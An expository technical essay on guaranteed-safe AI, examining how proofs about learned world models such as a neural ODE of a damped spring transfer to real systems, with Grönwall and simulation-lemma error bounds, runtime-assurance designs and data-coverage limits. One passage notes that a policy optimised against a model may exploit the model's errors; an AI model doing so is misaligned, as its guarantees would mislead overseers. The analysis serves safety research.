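# What the verification of small learned dynamics models implies for guaranteed-safe AI built on world models

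## Guaranteed-safe AI, neural ODEs and guarantees relative to a model

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems with a mathematical guarantee of safety. In each proposal, a program called the verifier certifies that an AI system meets a safety specification, which is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The certificate holds relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the AI system's actions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are among the paper's co-authors. Dalrymple works at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which has spent public money on a programme on the idea.

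Dalrymple and colleagues propose guaranteed-safe AI because tests can find failures but cannot show that none remain. They give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for several months before release. Users got around its safety measures within a day. For advanced AI, they want the kind of quantified assurance that regulators demand for aircraft and nuclear plants.

Critics dispute whether a proof relative to a model can justify that much confidence, and the dispute is hard to settle for world models that nobody has built yet. But researchers have proved properties of small neural networks that learn how a physical system moves, and in many cases they know the system well enough to check the proofs against it.

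### The three components

In their definition, Dalrymple and colleagues set one condition on each component. The safety specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model, such as a formal proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The world model should cover every future effect of the AI system and its environment that is relevant to the specification, and where feasible it should err on the side of including too much.

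An appendix makes this formal. A policy (the AI system's rule for choosing actions) maps past observations and actions to a distribution over next actions. A world model maps a state and an action to a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification gives each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. A guaranteed-safe AI system consists of a policy, a world model, a specification and a verifier whose result falls in a permitted range. The formula has no symbol for the environment's actual behaviour, which enters only through the requirement that the world model cover all relevant effects.

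Without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. One of the paper's examples is a DNA synthesis screening system that should reject any sequence somebody could use to make a pathogen. Whether an output is acceptable depends on biology, so the proof needs a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would give if it worked:

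- Level 0: no explicit world model; assumptions about the world lie hidden in the training data and the system's design.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator of the world.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by checking that it gives enough credence to particular models written by humans.
- Level 3: one or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps produced with machine learning, that human experts have audited in full.
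- Level 4: models of real phenomena, with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5: no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

A single system can mix levels. For example, it might use a rigorous model of its own sensors and a looser model of the people around it. A small network fitted to recordings of a physical system belongs most naturally at Level 1.

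### A neural ODE for a weight on a spring

A neural ODE is a differential equation dx/dt = g(x) whose right-hand side g is a neural network. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova et al., 2018) introduced it as a new kind of deep network, in which g gives the rate at which a state changes and a standard numerical solver computes the path from those rates. In the applications relevant here, the state is physical, and researchers fit g to data from a real system dx/dt = f(x).

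Take a damped oscillator, a weight that bobs on a spring and gradually comes to rest. Its state consists of two numbers, the position q and the velocity v. *Incorporating NODE with Pre-trained Neural Differential Operator for Learning Dynamics* (2021) uses the version

dq/dt = v
dv/dt = −(ω² + γ²)q − 2γv

with γ = 0.1 and ω = 1. These two lines are f. The weight completes a swing about every 6.3 time units and loses a little under half its amplitude each time, so on a plot of velocity against position its path spirals in to the origin. The network that has to stand in for f has a single hidden layer of 20 units, which makes about a hundred adjustable weights. The data are 30 trajectories from different starting positions and velocities. They record only the position, and a second, pre-trained network has to estimate the velocity from it.

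The network is trained on recordings of motion, which contain no direct values of f. *Exact Fixed-Point Constraints in Neural-ODEs* (2026) describes the usual procedure for an unknown system. Training starts the solver at an observed state, runs the current g forward, compares the result with the observations that followed, and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. In that paper's experiment each forward run lasted at most one time unit, so the training never penalised errors that build up over longer runs. The ordinary networks in the comparison settled at resting points displaced from the true ones, and their errors were the same at time 100 as at time 30. In a model of the weight on the spring, the same kind of error would make the weight come to rest slightly off centre and stay there.

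Two distances measure the error of such a model. Model mismatch, written ε, is the largest difference between f and g over a stated region. Trajectory error is the distance between the state the model predicts and the true state at a given time. A small ε limits only the error in the rates of change. Errors in the rates accumulate along the path, so the trajectory error also depends on the horizon, the length of time a guarantee covers. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Favors the Generalization of Neural ODEs*, illustrate this with a two-dimensional spiral. Their network fits the spiral it was trained on but does much worse on one with different parameters.

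A safety proof must cover more than one predicted path because nobody knows the starting state exactly. Suppose the weight starts with a position between 0.9 and 1.1 and a velocity between −0.1 and 0.1, and the spring breaks if the position ever reaches 1.5. The allowed starting states form a small square in the plane. The reachable set at a given time is the set of all states the system can be in at that time, starting from any allowed state and subject to any disturbances. In this example, it is the shape the square has become by that time as it moves around the spiral. The safety specification is that no reachable set, up to a horizon of ten time units, contains a state with position 1.5 or more.

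Tools can rarely compute these sets exactly for a neural ODE. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, built a tool that computes a sound over-approximation, a set that contains every state the neural ODE can reach and possibly others. Methods of this type move the whole set forward by a short time step, enlarge it enough to cover any error from simplifying the calculation, and repeat. If the enlarged sets stay clear of the unsafe region, the neural ODE is safe from all of the infinitely many starting states, which no number of simulations could establish. If they overlap the unsafe region, the result is inconclusive, because the neural ODE may not be able to reach any of the states in the overlap.

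Soundness in this sense relates the computed set to the neural ODE, not to the actual weight and spring.

The same paper includes a small example with all the parts of guaranteed-safe AI. A neural-network controller keeps a car at a safe distance from the car ahead. The controller corresponds to the AI system, the equations of motion to the world model, and the safe distance to the specification. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues verified the same controller with three models: the benchmark's original equations, and a linear and a nonlinear neural ODE trained on simulation data. They found it safe with all three. The reachable sets were largely similar, smallest for the original equations and largest for the linear neural ODE. This is encouraging, but similar reachable sets don't bound the difference between the equations that produced them, and the original equations are themselves only a model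 of a car.

### From the model to the system

A proof of this kind provides a model-relative guarantee, meaning that the specification holds in the model. Users want a transferred guarantee, which is a claim about the real system. A transferred guarantee requires both the model-relative guarantee and a bound on the mismatch between the model and the real system.

- Premise A: in the model, every trajectory from an allowed starting state stays at least a margin m away from the unsafe set, up to the horizon.
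- Premise B: over the same horizon, the true trajectory stays within m of the model's trajectory from the same start.
- Conclusion: the real system is safe up to the horizon.

This step follows from the triangle inequality. If the predicted state is at least m from every unsafe state, and the true state is less than m from the predicted one, the true state cannot be unsafe. Suppose a verifier shows that the weight's position in the learned model never exceeds 1.2. The margin is then 0.3, and the real spring is safe if the trajectory error stays below 0.3 for all ten time units.

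The verifier proves Premise A by computing with g, a formula stored on a computer. Premise B is a claim about the world, and that computation provides no evidence about it. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), which covers proofs about computer-controlled machines, gives the example of a verified model of a bouncing ball. If its input file is renamed from "bouncing-ball" to "car", the proof still succeeds, but this does not make any car safer. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise says that formal verification gives a complete guarantee "given specified assumptions", and adds that current methods cannot yet give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier AI systems.

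A larger margin m makes Premise B easier to satisfy and Premise A harder. Suppose the best available bound on the oscillator's trajectory error is 5, but the unsafe region begins 0.3 beyond anything the model reaches. The bound may be true, but it is vacuous, meaning that it is too loose to exclude any outcome of interest.

Engineers who verify physical machines often drop the margin and state both premises in terms of sets. The model's reachable sets must avoid the unsafe region and contain the real system's reachable sets. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes this containment as necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties to the real system. The paper also acknowledges that a real system's true reachable set is unavailable, so measurements have to stand in for it. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development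 of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires containment only for a finite collection of test cases, and applies the method to a car's brake system on a test bench. Its guarantee for conditions outside the test cases is statistical.

Containment at each moment is enough for a specification such as "never enter this region", but it is too weak for specifications about the order of events. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, consider a pendulum at rest that gets one random displacement, to the left or to the right. Its angle is either a or −a at the first step and stays the same at the second. A real pendulum that could jump from one side to the other between those steps would have the same possible angles as the model at each step. Containment would hold, but "never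 changes sides" could be proved for the model and still be false for the real pendulum. Premise B therefore has to be as strong as the specification requires.

### Why the small case is informative

The oscillator's equations have an exact solution, so anyone can check the conclusion by hand. From the starting states above, the position never exceeds about 1.12. An experimenter can therefore train a network, run a verifier on it, and compare the resulting guarantee with the oscillator's true behavior.

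When f has a formula but no exact solution, a computer can do the whole inference. In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) train a network N on samples of a known f, then use an automated solver to search the region for a point where N and f differ by more than a chosen bound. If the solver finds one, they add it to the training data and repeat the process. If it proves that none exists, they define a new model, dx/dt = N(x) + d, where the disturbance d can take any value up to that bound. Every trajectory of the original system within the region is then also a trajectory of the new model, because at each instant some permitted d equals the difference between f and N. So if no trajectory of the new model reaches a bad state, none of the original system's does either. Both premises are now theorems, but the solver needed the formula for f to prove the second, and the "real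 system" in this result is itself a set of equations.

If f is known only from samples, bounding ε over a whole region also requires a limit on how much f and the network g can change between the sampled points. Their Lipschitz constants provide this limit, since a Lipschitz constant L bounds how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. For the oscillator, L is about 1.11. Suppose the network's constant is 1.2, and an experimenter can measure f at every point of a grid with spacing 0.01, over the square where position and velocity both lie between −2 and 2. That takes about 161,000 measurements. The dispersion of the data, which is the greatest distance from any point in the square to the nearest data point, is about 0.007. The difference between f and g can therefore change by at most (1.11 + 1.2) × 0.007, or about 0.016, between any point in the square and the nearest grid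 point. So if f and g differ by no more than 0.01 at the grid points, ε is below 0.03 over the whole square.

The figure of 1.11 comes from the equations. For an unknown system, it would be an assumption about how smooth the dynamics are. No set of measurements could confirm it, because f could always have a narrow spike between the data points.

Real data also cover the plane much less evenly than a grid does. *Learning Dynamics from Noisy Measurements using Deep Learning with a Runge-Kutta Constraint* (2021) reports that, for a damped system with cubic terms, the learned dynamics are poor in the parts of the plane where there are no data. *Neural ODEs with Irregular and Noisy Data* (2022) plots the difference between learned and true dynamics for a system of the same kind at several noise levels, and finds that a standard neural ODE fails to identify the dynamics accurately. Drawing such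 a plot requires knowing the true dynamics f. The main advantage of the small case is that f is known, so when a guarantee fails, one can see which premise was false and where.

### Why it may mislead

The proposals call for richer world models than a black box with a hundred weights. An audited causal model, or one derived from physical law, may stay accurate in regions without data where a plain network does not. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned models that build, alongside their predictions, a symbolic abstraction that a verifier can reason about, and cites earlier work in which the abstraction's error can be measured. Failures of black-box fits are weak evidence against these richer models.

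A world model can also allow for more than one possible path. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to cover every behaviour in the set. Premise B then requires only that what people really do is somewhere in the set, though a larger set makes Premise A harder to prove. They use probabilities to handle uncertainty about the model itself. If the model is wrong with probability at most p at each step, a specification proved over n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. This bound depends on the value of p, which is another claim about the world. For p = 0.001, the bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000.

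They would also monitor the system while it runs, switch to a trustworthy backup if the model's predictions start to fail, and issue guarantees for a short horizon at a time. A neural ODE on its own has none of these protections, so a result about how badly it does over a long horizon may matter less for a system that has them.

In other respects, the small case is easier than the real one. The oscillator always obeys the same law, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues tell designers to assume that powerful AI will create situations nobody has seen before, where a model fitted to past data is least reliable. The oscillator's specification is also easy to write, since it is a single threshold on a single number. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of "harm" in terms of causes and utilities, but they call applying it in a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge".

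## Theorems on how model error grows with time

Satisfying Premise B requires turning a bound on the mismatch ε into a bound on the trajectory error. The standard tool is Grönwall's inequality, which Thomas Grönwall published in 1919.

### The Grönwall bound

Let x(t) be the true trajectory, with dx/dt = f(x), and let y(t) be the model's, with dy/dt = g(y). Let r(t) be the distance between them. Both start from the same state, so r(0) = 0.

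1. The distance between two moving points grows no faster than the difference between their velocities, so dr/dt ≤ |f(x) − g(y)|.
2. Adding and subtracting f(y), the true rate of change at the model's state, gives |f(x) − g(y)| ≤ |f(x) − f(y)| + |f(y) − g(y)|.
3. The term |f(x) − f(y)| compares the true law at two states a distance r apart, so it is at most L·r, where L is the Lipschitz constant of f. The term |f(y) − g(y)| compares the two laws at a single state, so it is at most ε. Hence dr/dt ≤ L·r + ε.
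4. The fastest growth this permits is the solution of dr/dt = L·r + ε that starts at zero, and so r(T) ≤ ε(e^(LT) − 1)/L.

For short times the bound is close to εT, the accumulated mismatch. After a time of about 1/L it grows roughly exponentially, because the true law can drive two states further apart once they differ.

The values of ε and L only have to hold over a region that contains both trajectories. If the model's trajectory stays further from the region's edge than the error bound, the true trajectory stays inside too, because it would have to break the bound before it could leave.

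No proof that uses only ε and L can give a tighter bound than this, because the error in some systems reaches it exactly. Take a model with dy/dt = Ly and a true system with dx/dt = Lx + ε, both starting at zero. The model stays at zero, while the true state reaches ε(e^(LT) − 1)/L at time T. A pencil balanced on its tip behaves roughly like this. The model predicts that it will stand, but a draught too weak to notice tips it over.

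With L = 2, the bound comes to:

| Horizon T | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 110 | 1.1 |

Suppose the verifier has shown that the model stays at least m = 0.1 away from every unsafe state. The error bound reaches m at time ln(1 + Lm/ε)/L, which is the usable horizon. For L = 2 and ε = 0.01, this is 1.5. Reducing ε a hundredfold extends the horizon only to 3.8. Each tenfold reduction adds about 1.15 units of time, so a horizon of 10 would need ε near 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

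The Grönwall bound is no better for the weight on a spring. Its L is 1.11, and the grid of measurements described earlier put ε below 0.03. Over ten time units, the bound on trajectory error grows to about 1,800, which is vacuous in a square four units wide. It stays below the margin of 0.3 only for the first 2.2 time units, about a third of an oscillation.

L can be the Lipschitz constant of either the true system or the network. The derivation above used f(y) as the intermediate term, so L belonged to the true system and ε had to hold only at states the model visits. Using g(x) instead gives the same formula with the network's Lipschitz constant, which a computer can bound from the weights, but ε must then hold at the states the real system visits. The two constants are easy to confuse. *Structure-Preserving Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Stiff Systems* (Alvarez Loya, Serino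 and colleagues, 2025) proves a Grönwall bound for a neural ODE that consists of a matrix plus a small network. The theorem identifies L as the network's constant, but the proof applies L to the true nonlinear term. The bound also includes any error in the starting state, multiplied by the same exponential factor.

### Systems in which errors die out

The constant L is the same whether differences in the law push nearby states apart or pull them together, so the Grönwall bound assumes the worst. A system is contracting, with rate c > 0, if the distance between any two of its trajectories shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct). The condition on f is that

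(x − y) · (f(x) − f(y)) ≤ −c|x − y|²

for every pair of states x and y in the region. With this in place of the Lipschitz bound, step 3 becomes dr/dt ≤ −c·r + ε, and the trajectory error is at most ε(1 − e^(−cT))/c. It never exceeds ε/c, however long the horizon. For ε = 0.01 and c = 0.5, that is 0.02 forever.

The damped oscillator qualifies if we measure distance in suitable coordinates. If we replace the velocity v with w = v + γq, the oscillator's law becomes a pure rotation combined with uniform shrinking at rate γ = 0.1. This change of coordinates enlarges the mismatch by at most about 5%. With ε = 0.03, the position error stays just under 0.2 over ten time units. The margin was 0.3, so the safety proof transfers to the real spring. The Grönwall bound for the same system, network and horizon was 1,800, and the only added information here is that friction brings nearby trajectories together.

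Contraction is a demanding property, though, because it requires all trajectories in the region to approach one another. This rules out a region with two separate resting points, since a system started at either one stays there. It also rules out chaotic systems and sustained oscillations like a heartbeat, in which two copies started out of step can remain so. Other systems neither shrink nor amplify the distance between trajectories. If a car's model is slightly wrong about its speed, for example, nothing in the physics corrects the predicted position, and the error grows like εT.

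For a system with known equations, one can check the contraction inequality directly or prove it from damping and friction. For an unknown f, the inequality is a claim about every pair of states, and samples cannot establish it without a regularity premise. If the derivation uses g(x) as the intermediate term, however, only the model has to be contracting, and a computer can check that from the network. The bound ε/c then holds without assuming that the real system is contracting, provided that ε is valid at the states the real system visits.

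This matters because engineers can build stability into a network. Alvarez Loya and colleagues parameterise the matrix in their neural ODE so that its eigenvalues have real parts below a chosen limit. When the limit is negative and the remaining nonlinear part has a small enough Lipschitz constant, they prove that the model is stable near a resting point. They choose the limit from what they already know about the problem: in one example, from an analysis of its known equations. (Their error bound still grows exponentially even for these stable models, because it uses the size of the matrix, which is positive whether the matrix damps motion or amplifies it.)

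Imposing contraction on a model doesn't make the real system contract. Suppose the model has a single resting point and contracts toward it at rate c, while the real system has a second resting point a distance d away. At that second point the true rate of change is zero, but the model's is at least c·d. The mismatch ε is therefore at least c·d, and the bound ε/c is at least d. The theorem still holds, provided that ε is the largest mismatch over the region. An experimenter with data only from around the first resting point would measure a small ε and wrongly conclude that the error stays small everywhere.

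### Steps and probabilities

World models in AI usually advance in discrete steps, and many of them predict a probability distribution over next states. Most of the theory for these comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from reward which actions to take. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove the step-wise counterpart of the Grönwall bound. Suppose that the model's prediction one step ahead is off by at most Δ, from every state and under every action. Let K be the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. After n steps of a fixed sequence of actions, the error is at most

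Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

Here K can be the smaller of the model's constant and the true system's. The sum grows exponentially if K is above 1, equals nΔ if K is 1, and never exceeds Δ/(1 − K) in the contracting case, where K is below 1. Cutting continuous time into steps of length h and setting K = e^(Lh) recovers the Grönwall bound exactly. Asadi and colleagues also show that the bound is tight for deterministic linear models, so working in discrete time does not avoid the exponential growth either.

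When the dynamics are random, Δ has to compare two distributions. The paper uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance you must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If a model predicts that a robot will end up a millimetre from where it really goes, the Wasserstein error is a millimetre.

The older result in this field is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved in 2002. It measures model error as misplaced probability. Let p be the largest share of probability that the model gives to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. Let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1, and let a reward count γ times as much for every step of delay. The value of a policy is its expected total. With γ = 0.99 the most a policy can earn is 100, and the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 100 steps. If the model has the rewards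 right, the lemma limits the difference between a policy's value in the model and in reality to

γp/(1 − γ)².

The bound grows with the square of the horizon because the model can go wrong at any step, and each mistake can spoil all the rewards that follow. For p = 0.01 the bound is 99 out of a maximum possible 100, which excludes almost nothing. For p = 0.05 it is 495, which is above the maximum and so excludes nothing.

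Part of this comes from the proof. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) points out that the usual argument adds p to the misplaced probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 1. The paper instead tracks the overlap between the true and predicted distributions, and shows that after t steps it is still at least (1 − p)ᵗ. The resulting bound is about 50 for p = 0.01 and 83 for p = 0.05. No tighter bound is possible under the same conditions, because the error reaches this one when one process stays in a rewarding state forever and the other leaves it with probability p at each step and never returns. The conditions are symmetric, so the process that leaves may be the real world. A model that is 99% right at every step can therefore overstate a policy's value by a factor of two over this horizon.

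### The formula in the footnote

Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to safety in a footnote, which is the source of the (1 − p)ⁿ formula from the previous section. The number p is an upper bound on the chance that the model is wrong at any one step. If the model has been right so far, it is right at the next step with probability at least 1 − p. Multiplying these probabilities shows that it is right at all n steps with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ, and in that case the proof covers the real run.

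Bian and Abate (2017) proved a bound on how model error grows with time in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*; Alessandro Abate is also a co-author of the guaranteed-safe AI paper. They consider two systems that jump at random between labelled states and can match each other's moves to within p at every step. The probability of any property that depends on k steps then differs between the systems by at most 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and no smaller bound holds in general. This result depends on how a match is defined. Bian and Abate show that under a simpler definition of per-step closeness from the literature, the probabilities of reaching a given state can differ by as much as 1 after two steps, however small the per-step error.

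The formula is sound, but safety with probability 99% over a million steps requires p to be about 10⁻⁸. A system that makes ten decisions a second completes a million steps in 28 hours, and to reach 99% over a year it would need p near 3 × 10⁻¹¹. With no time limit, the formula gives a safety probability of zero for any positive p. Separate bounds exist for the probability of ever reaching a state, and *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) shows that one of these is also tight.

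Dalrymple and colleagues introduce the formula as "a very simple example", for a case in which "we have reason to believe" the bound on p. Such a reason is hard to find when p is this small. Another theorem of Bian and Abate implies that an observer who watches a million steps, and guesses whether they came from the model or from a system that differs from it by p = 10⁻⁸ per step, can be right at most 50.5% of the time. So a p this small makes the guarantee strong, but it also makes the difference between model and system almost undetectable in a record of that length. What longer records could establish depends on further assumptions about the data.

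A learned differential equation is slightly off at every step, so if any error counts as wrong, it is wrong with probability 1 and the formula (1 − p)ⁿ guarantees nothing. Asadi and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that moves a state left or right by one amount and a model that moves it by a slightly different amount. The two distributions can fail to overlap at all, however close the amounts are. The natural fix is to count a step as wrong only if the prediction misses by more than some tolerance. *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations* (Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate, 2016) takes a similar approach, developing relations between models that trade a deviation in probability against a distance between outputs. Errors within the tolerance still accumulate along the trajectory at a rate that depends on L, and the chance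 of avoiding larger errors shrinks as (1 − p)ⁿ, so a guarantee for a learned physical model has to account for both.

Then there is the matter of where p holds. The footnote needs it at the states the certified policy will actually visit. The simulation lemma is safe on this point because it takes the maximum over all states and actions, but, as Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, observe, nobody can easily achieve or assess that maximum in practice. What training measures is the average error on data that some earlier policy collected. The survey therefore gives a second version of the lemma, which uses the average error and adds a penalty for how far the new policy's choices diverge from those of the policy that gathered the data. The penalty is

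2√2 · √D/(1 − γ)²,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, and rewards are at most 1. With γ = 0.99 this exceeds the largest possible value of 100 as soon as D passes about 0.0000125. So even if the model were perfect on its training distribution, the theorem would tell us nothing about a policy that behaves noticeably differently from the one that produced the data. Real policies often do much better than this worst case. But a new AI system is useful largely because it does something new, and if its designers searched for a policy that scores well in the model, the search may have favoured policies that benefit from the model's errors.

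The formula is too pessimistic when model errors are persistent, as they often are. A model that omits a relevant force omits it at every step. If there is a 1% chance that the model has such a flaw and it is otherwise exact, the chance of safety is at least 99% for any number of steps. Treating the 1% as a fresh risk at each step would give 37% after a hundred steps. Someone who assumes this all-or-nothing uncertainty can extend the horizon without lowering the 99% bound, but they have to defend the claim that the model is exact unless it has such a flaw.

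### Verifying a short window at a time

All of these bounds allow only modest error growth over short times. Some reinforcement learning studies already run their learned models for fewer than ten steps at a time because errors compound, according to the survey by Luo and colleagues. Another remedy in the survey is to train a model to predict a block of many steps at once. Errors then don't compound within the block, because the model doesn't build on its own predictions, but the many-step prediction is harder to learn and can have a larger error of its own.

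The short-horizon guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues propose rest on the same idea. Operations would shut down or move to a safe mode unless someone had verified the AI system for the next period before the current one ended. Sensors measure the state again between periods, so each new proof starts from the system's actual state.

Regular measurements work very well for limiting trajectory error. The error can still grow exponentially within each window, but it restarts from a small value at each new measurement. With ε = 0.01 and L = 2 again, windows of half a time unit, and measurements accurate to 0.01, the measurement error can grow to 0.027 by the end of a window and the mismatch can add another 0.009. The total therefore stays under 0.04 in every window, within the margin of 0.1. Without new measurements, the error bound reached that margin at time 1.5.

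The probability in the footnote does not restart with each window, because the model can still be wrong on any of a million steps when they are divided into windows of ten. A fresh measurement of the state removes the accumulated error but does not correct the model dynamics that produced it. Shorter windows improve this probability only if the system can detect an error and recover from it before it causes harm.

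A safety proof that covers only a short window can succeed even when a crash is already unavoidable. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second toward a wall and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 75 metres to stop. When it is 40 metres from the wall, it can no longer stop in time, but a proof that covers the next half second will succeed because the car will still be 25 metres away at the end. Each window must therefore be free of accidents and end in a state from which some backup can keep the system safe from then on. These states form the recoverable set.

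Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI have pointed to a design from control engineering that enforces exactly this. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, combine two controllers that nobody has verified with a decision module that somebody has. At each step:

- The advanced controller, which pursues the task, proposes one command.
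- The baseline controller extends that command into a full sequence meant to bring the system to safety.
- The decision module checks whether the sequence is permanently safe, meaning that if the system follows it and then repeats the last command forever, it stays within its limits under every disturbance the model allows.
- If the check succeeds, the module stores the new sequence and the system executes its first command. If the check fails, or takes too long, the system continues with the sequence stored earlier.

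The safety theorem follows by induction. The system starts with a stored sequence that is permanently safe, and the module replaces it only with another permanently safe sequence. Safety therefore holds whatever the two controllers output. This is attractive for AI because the advanced controller could be an arbitrarily opaque network.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft flying toward each other across a circle, with collision-avoidance networks as the baseline controller. In a run with fifteen aircraft and 240 state variables, two aircraft collided when the networks alone controlled them. With the decision module, all the aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart, just above the required minimum of 1,500 feet.

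### The premise about the recoverable set

The decision module in that run predicted the flights with the same equations that generated them, so ε was zero. With real aircraft, half a foot of trajectory error would have used up the slack. Designers could treat part of the 1,500 feet as a margin, because the standard for a near mid-air collision is a separation of 500 feet, but they would need a bound on the trajectory error to know whether the margin was enough. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that computing reachable sets assumes an accurate model, but they don't consider this overly burdensome because traditional control theory assumes it too. The assumption is reasonable for an aircraft with textbook equations, but much less so for a world model learned from data.

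The design requires every state the module classifies as recoverable to be recoverable. In the car example, suppose the module assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared, but the road is icy and the true figure is 3. The stopping distance is then 150 metres. At 80 metres from the wall, the module still classifies the car as recoverable, although the car can no longer stop in time. Measuring position and speed every half second, however precisely, does not reveal the error until the car brakes.

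The proof must also cover the whole recovery, which takes longer than the window. The car's window is half a second, but braking takes five seconds on a dry road. If the backup follows a fixed sequence of commands in an unstable system with ε = 0.01, L = 2 and a margin of 0.1, the Grönwall bound cannot certify a recovery that takes longer than 1.5 time units. The system must also stay safe indefinitely after the recovery. This is easy for a parked car or a landed drone. For aircraft that have to keep flying, the paper relies on the geometric fact that once the planes are flying nearly level and moving apart, continuing straight keeps them apart.

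Disturbances can undermine an argument of that kind. In another experiment, Mehmood and colleagues allowed for modelling errors by letting small disturbances act on each robot's position and velocity at every step. The module could still compute the reachable sets in about two milliseconds. Over twelve steps, those disturbances can shift a robot by up to 0.64 in each direction, and the robots must stay 1.7 apart. If such disturbances continued forever, no fixed command sequence would be permanently safe, because the disturbances alone could eventually push two robots into each other. A backup that responds to new measurements can do better. If it makes the system contracting around a safe state, the error stays below ε/c for as long as the backup runs.

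So the design needs a claim only about one backup manoeuvre and the state it ends in, rather than about everything an advanced controller might do over its lifetime. This narrower claim is much easier to establish, because a backup can be simple and engineers can test emergency braking on many surfaces more easily than they can test every journey. But the claim must still hold for the real system, including in the unusual states where emergencies begin, and ordinary operation provides little data about those states.

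It also assumes that a backup exists. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off the controller of a moving car would not be safe, and that each system needs a backup suited to its use. For some of the applications they list, it is unclear what the backup could be. A laboratory that has synthesised and shipped a DNA sequence cannot get it back by changing controllers, so the proof for that decision has to cover everything the recipient might do with the sequence.

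## Theorems on what finite data can show as dimension rises

Every bound on trajectory error requires a value for the mismatch ε, which for an unknown system must come from measurements. Measurements cover only finitely many states, so a bound on ε also needs an assumption about the states in between. The gaps between measured states must be small, and the amount of data this requires grows very quickly with the number of state variables.

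### The nearest-sample bound

The earlier calculation, which put ε below 0.03 for the weight on a spring, was a special case of a general bound. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) uses that bound to work out where a robot can trust a learned model.

Let e(x) = f(x) − g(x) be the mismatch at state x, and let M be a Lipschitz constant for e over the region. Let ρ be the dispersion of the data and E the largest mismatch at any data point. For any state x in the region, let z be the nearest data point.

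1. By the triangle inequality, |e(x)| ≤ |e(x) − e(z)| + |e(z)|.
2. The term |e(x) − e(z)| is at most M times the distance from x to z, and that distance is at most ρ.
3. The term |e(z)| is at most E, because z is a data point.

Hence ε ≤ Mρ + E. In a one-dimensional example from the paper, M = 0.192, ρ = 0.363 and E = 0.116, which gives ε ≤ 0.186.

The oscillator calculation used the sum of the Lipschitz constants of f and g as an upper bound on M. M can be much smaller if the network has learned the slopes of f as well as its values. But a low training error doesn't guarantee this, since a network can pass close to every data point and still wiggle between them.

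If all we know about a function is that its slope never exceeds 1, no method can guarantee an error smaller than the distance to the nearest data point. The survey *Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026) proves this for functions of one variable, and the same argument works for any number of variables. The function whose value at each state is the distance to the nearest data point has a slope of at most 1 and is zero at every data point. The same is true of its negative. Both functions produce the same data, so any method gives the same answer for both, and at each state that answer is wrong by at least the distance to the nearest data point for one of them. Krieg and Ullrich call such a function a fooling function. They add that choosing each measurement based on the earlier ones doesn't help in this problem.

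### The bump argument

Now suppose the experimenter assumes no limit on M at all. Let x₀ be any state that nobody measured, let r be its distance from the nearest data point, and add to f the bump

b(x) = H · max(0, 1 − |x − x₀|/r).

The bump is zero at every data point and has height H at x₀. A small magnet beside the track would add a similar bump to the oscillator's force law. The systems f and f + b produce identical data, so any method must give the same bound on ε for both. But their mismatches at x₀ differ by H, so at least one of them is H/2 or more. Since H can be as large as we like, every finite bound the method could give is false for some system that fits the data perfectly.

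Assuming only that f is smooth doesn't help. The product of the squared distances from x to all the data points, rescaled to equal H at x₀, is a polynomial, so it is infinitely differentiable, yet it is zero at every data point. The assumption has to include a numerical bound, such as a limit on the slope. A bump of height H and radius r has slope H/r, so with a limited slope, a narrow gap between data points leaves room only for a low bump.

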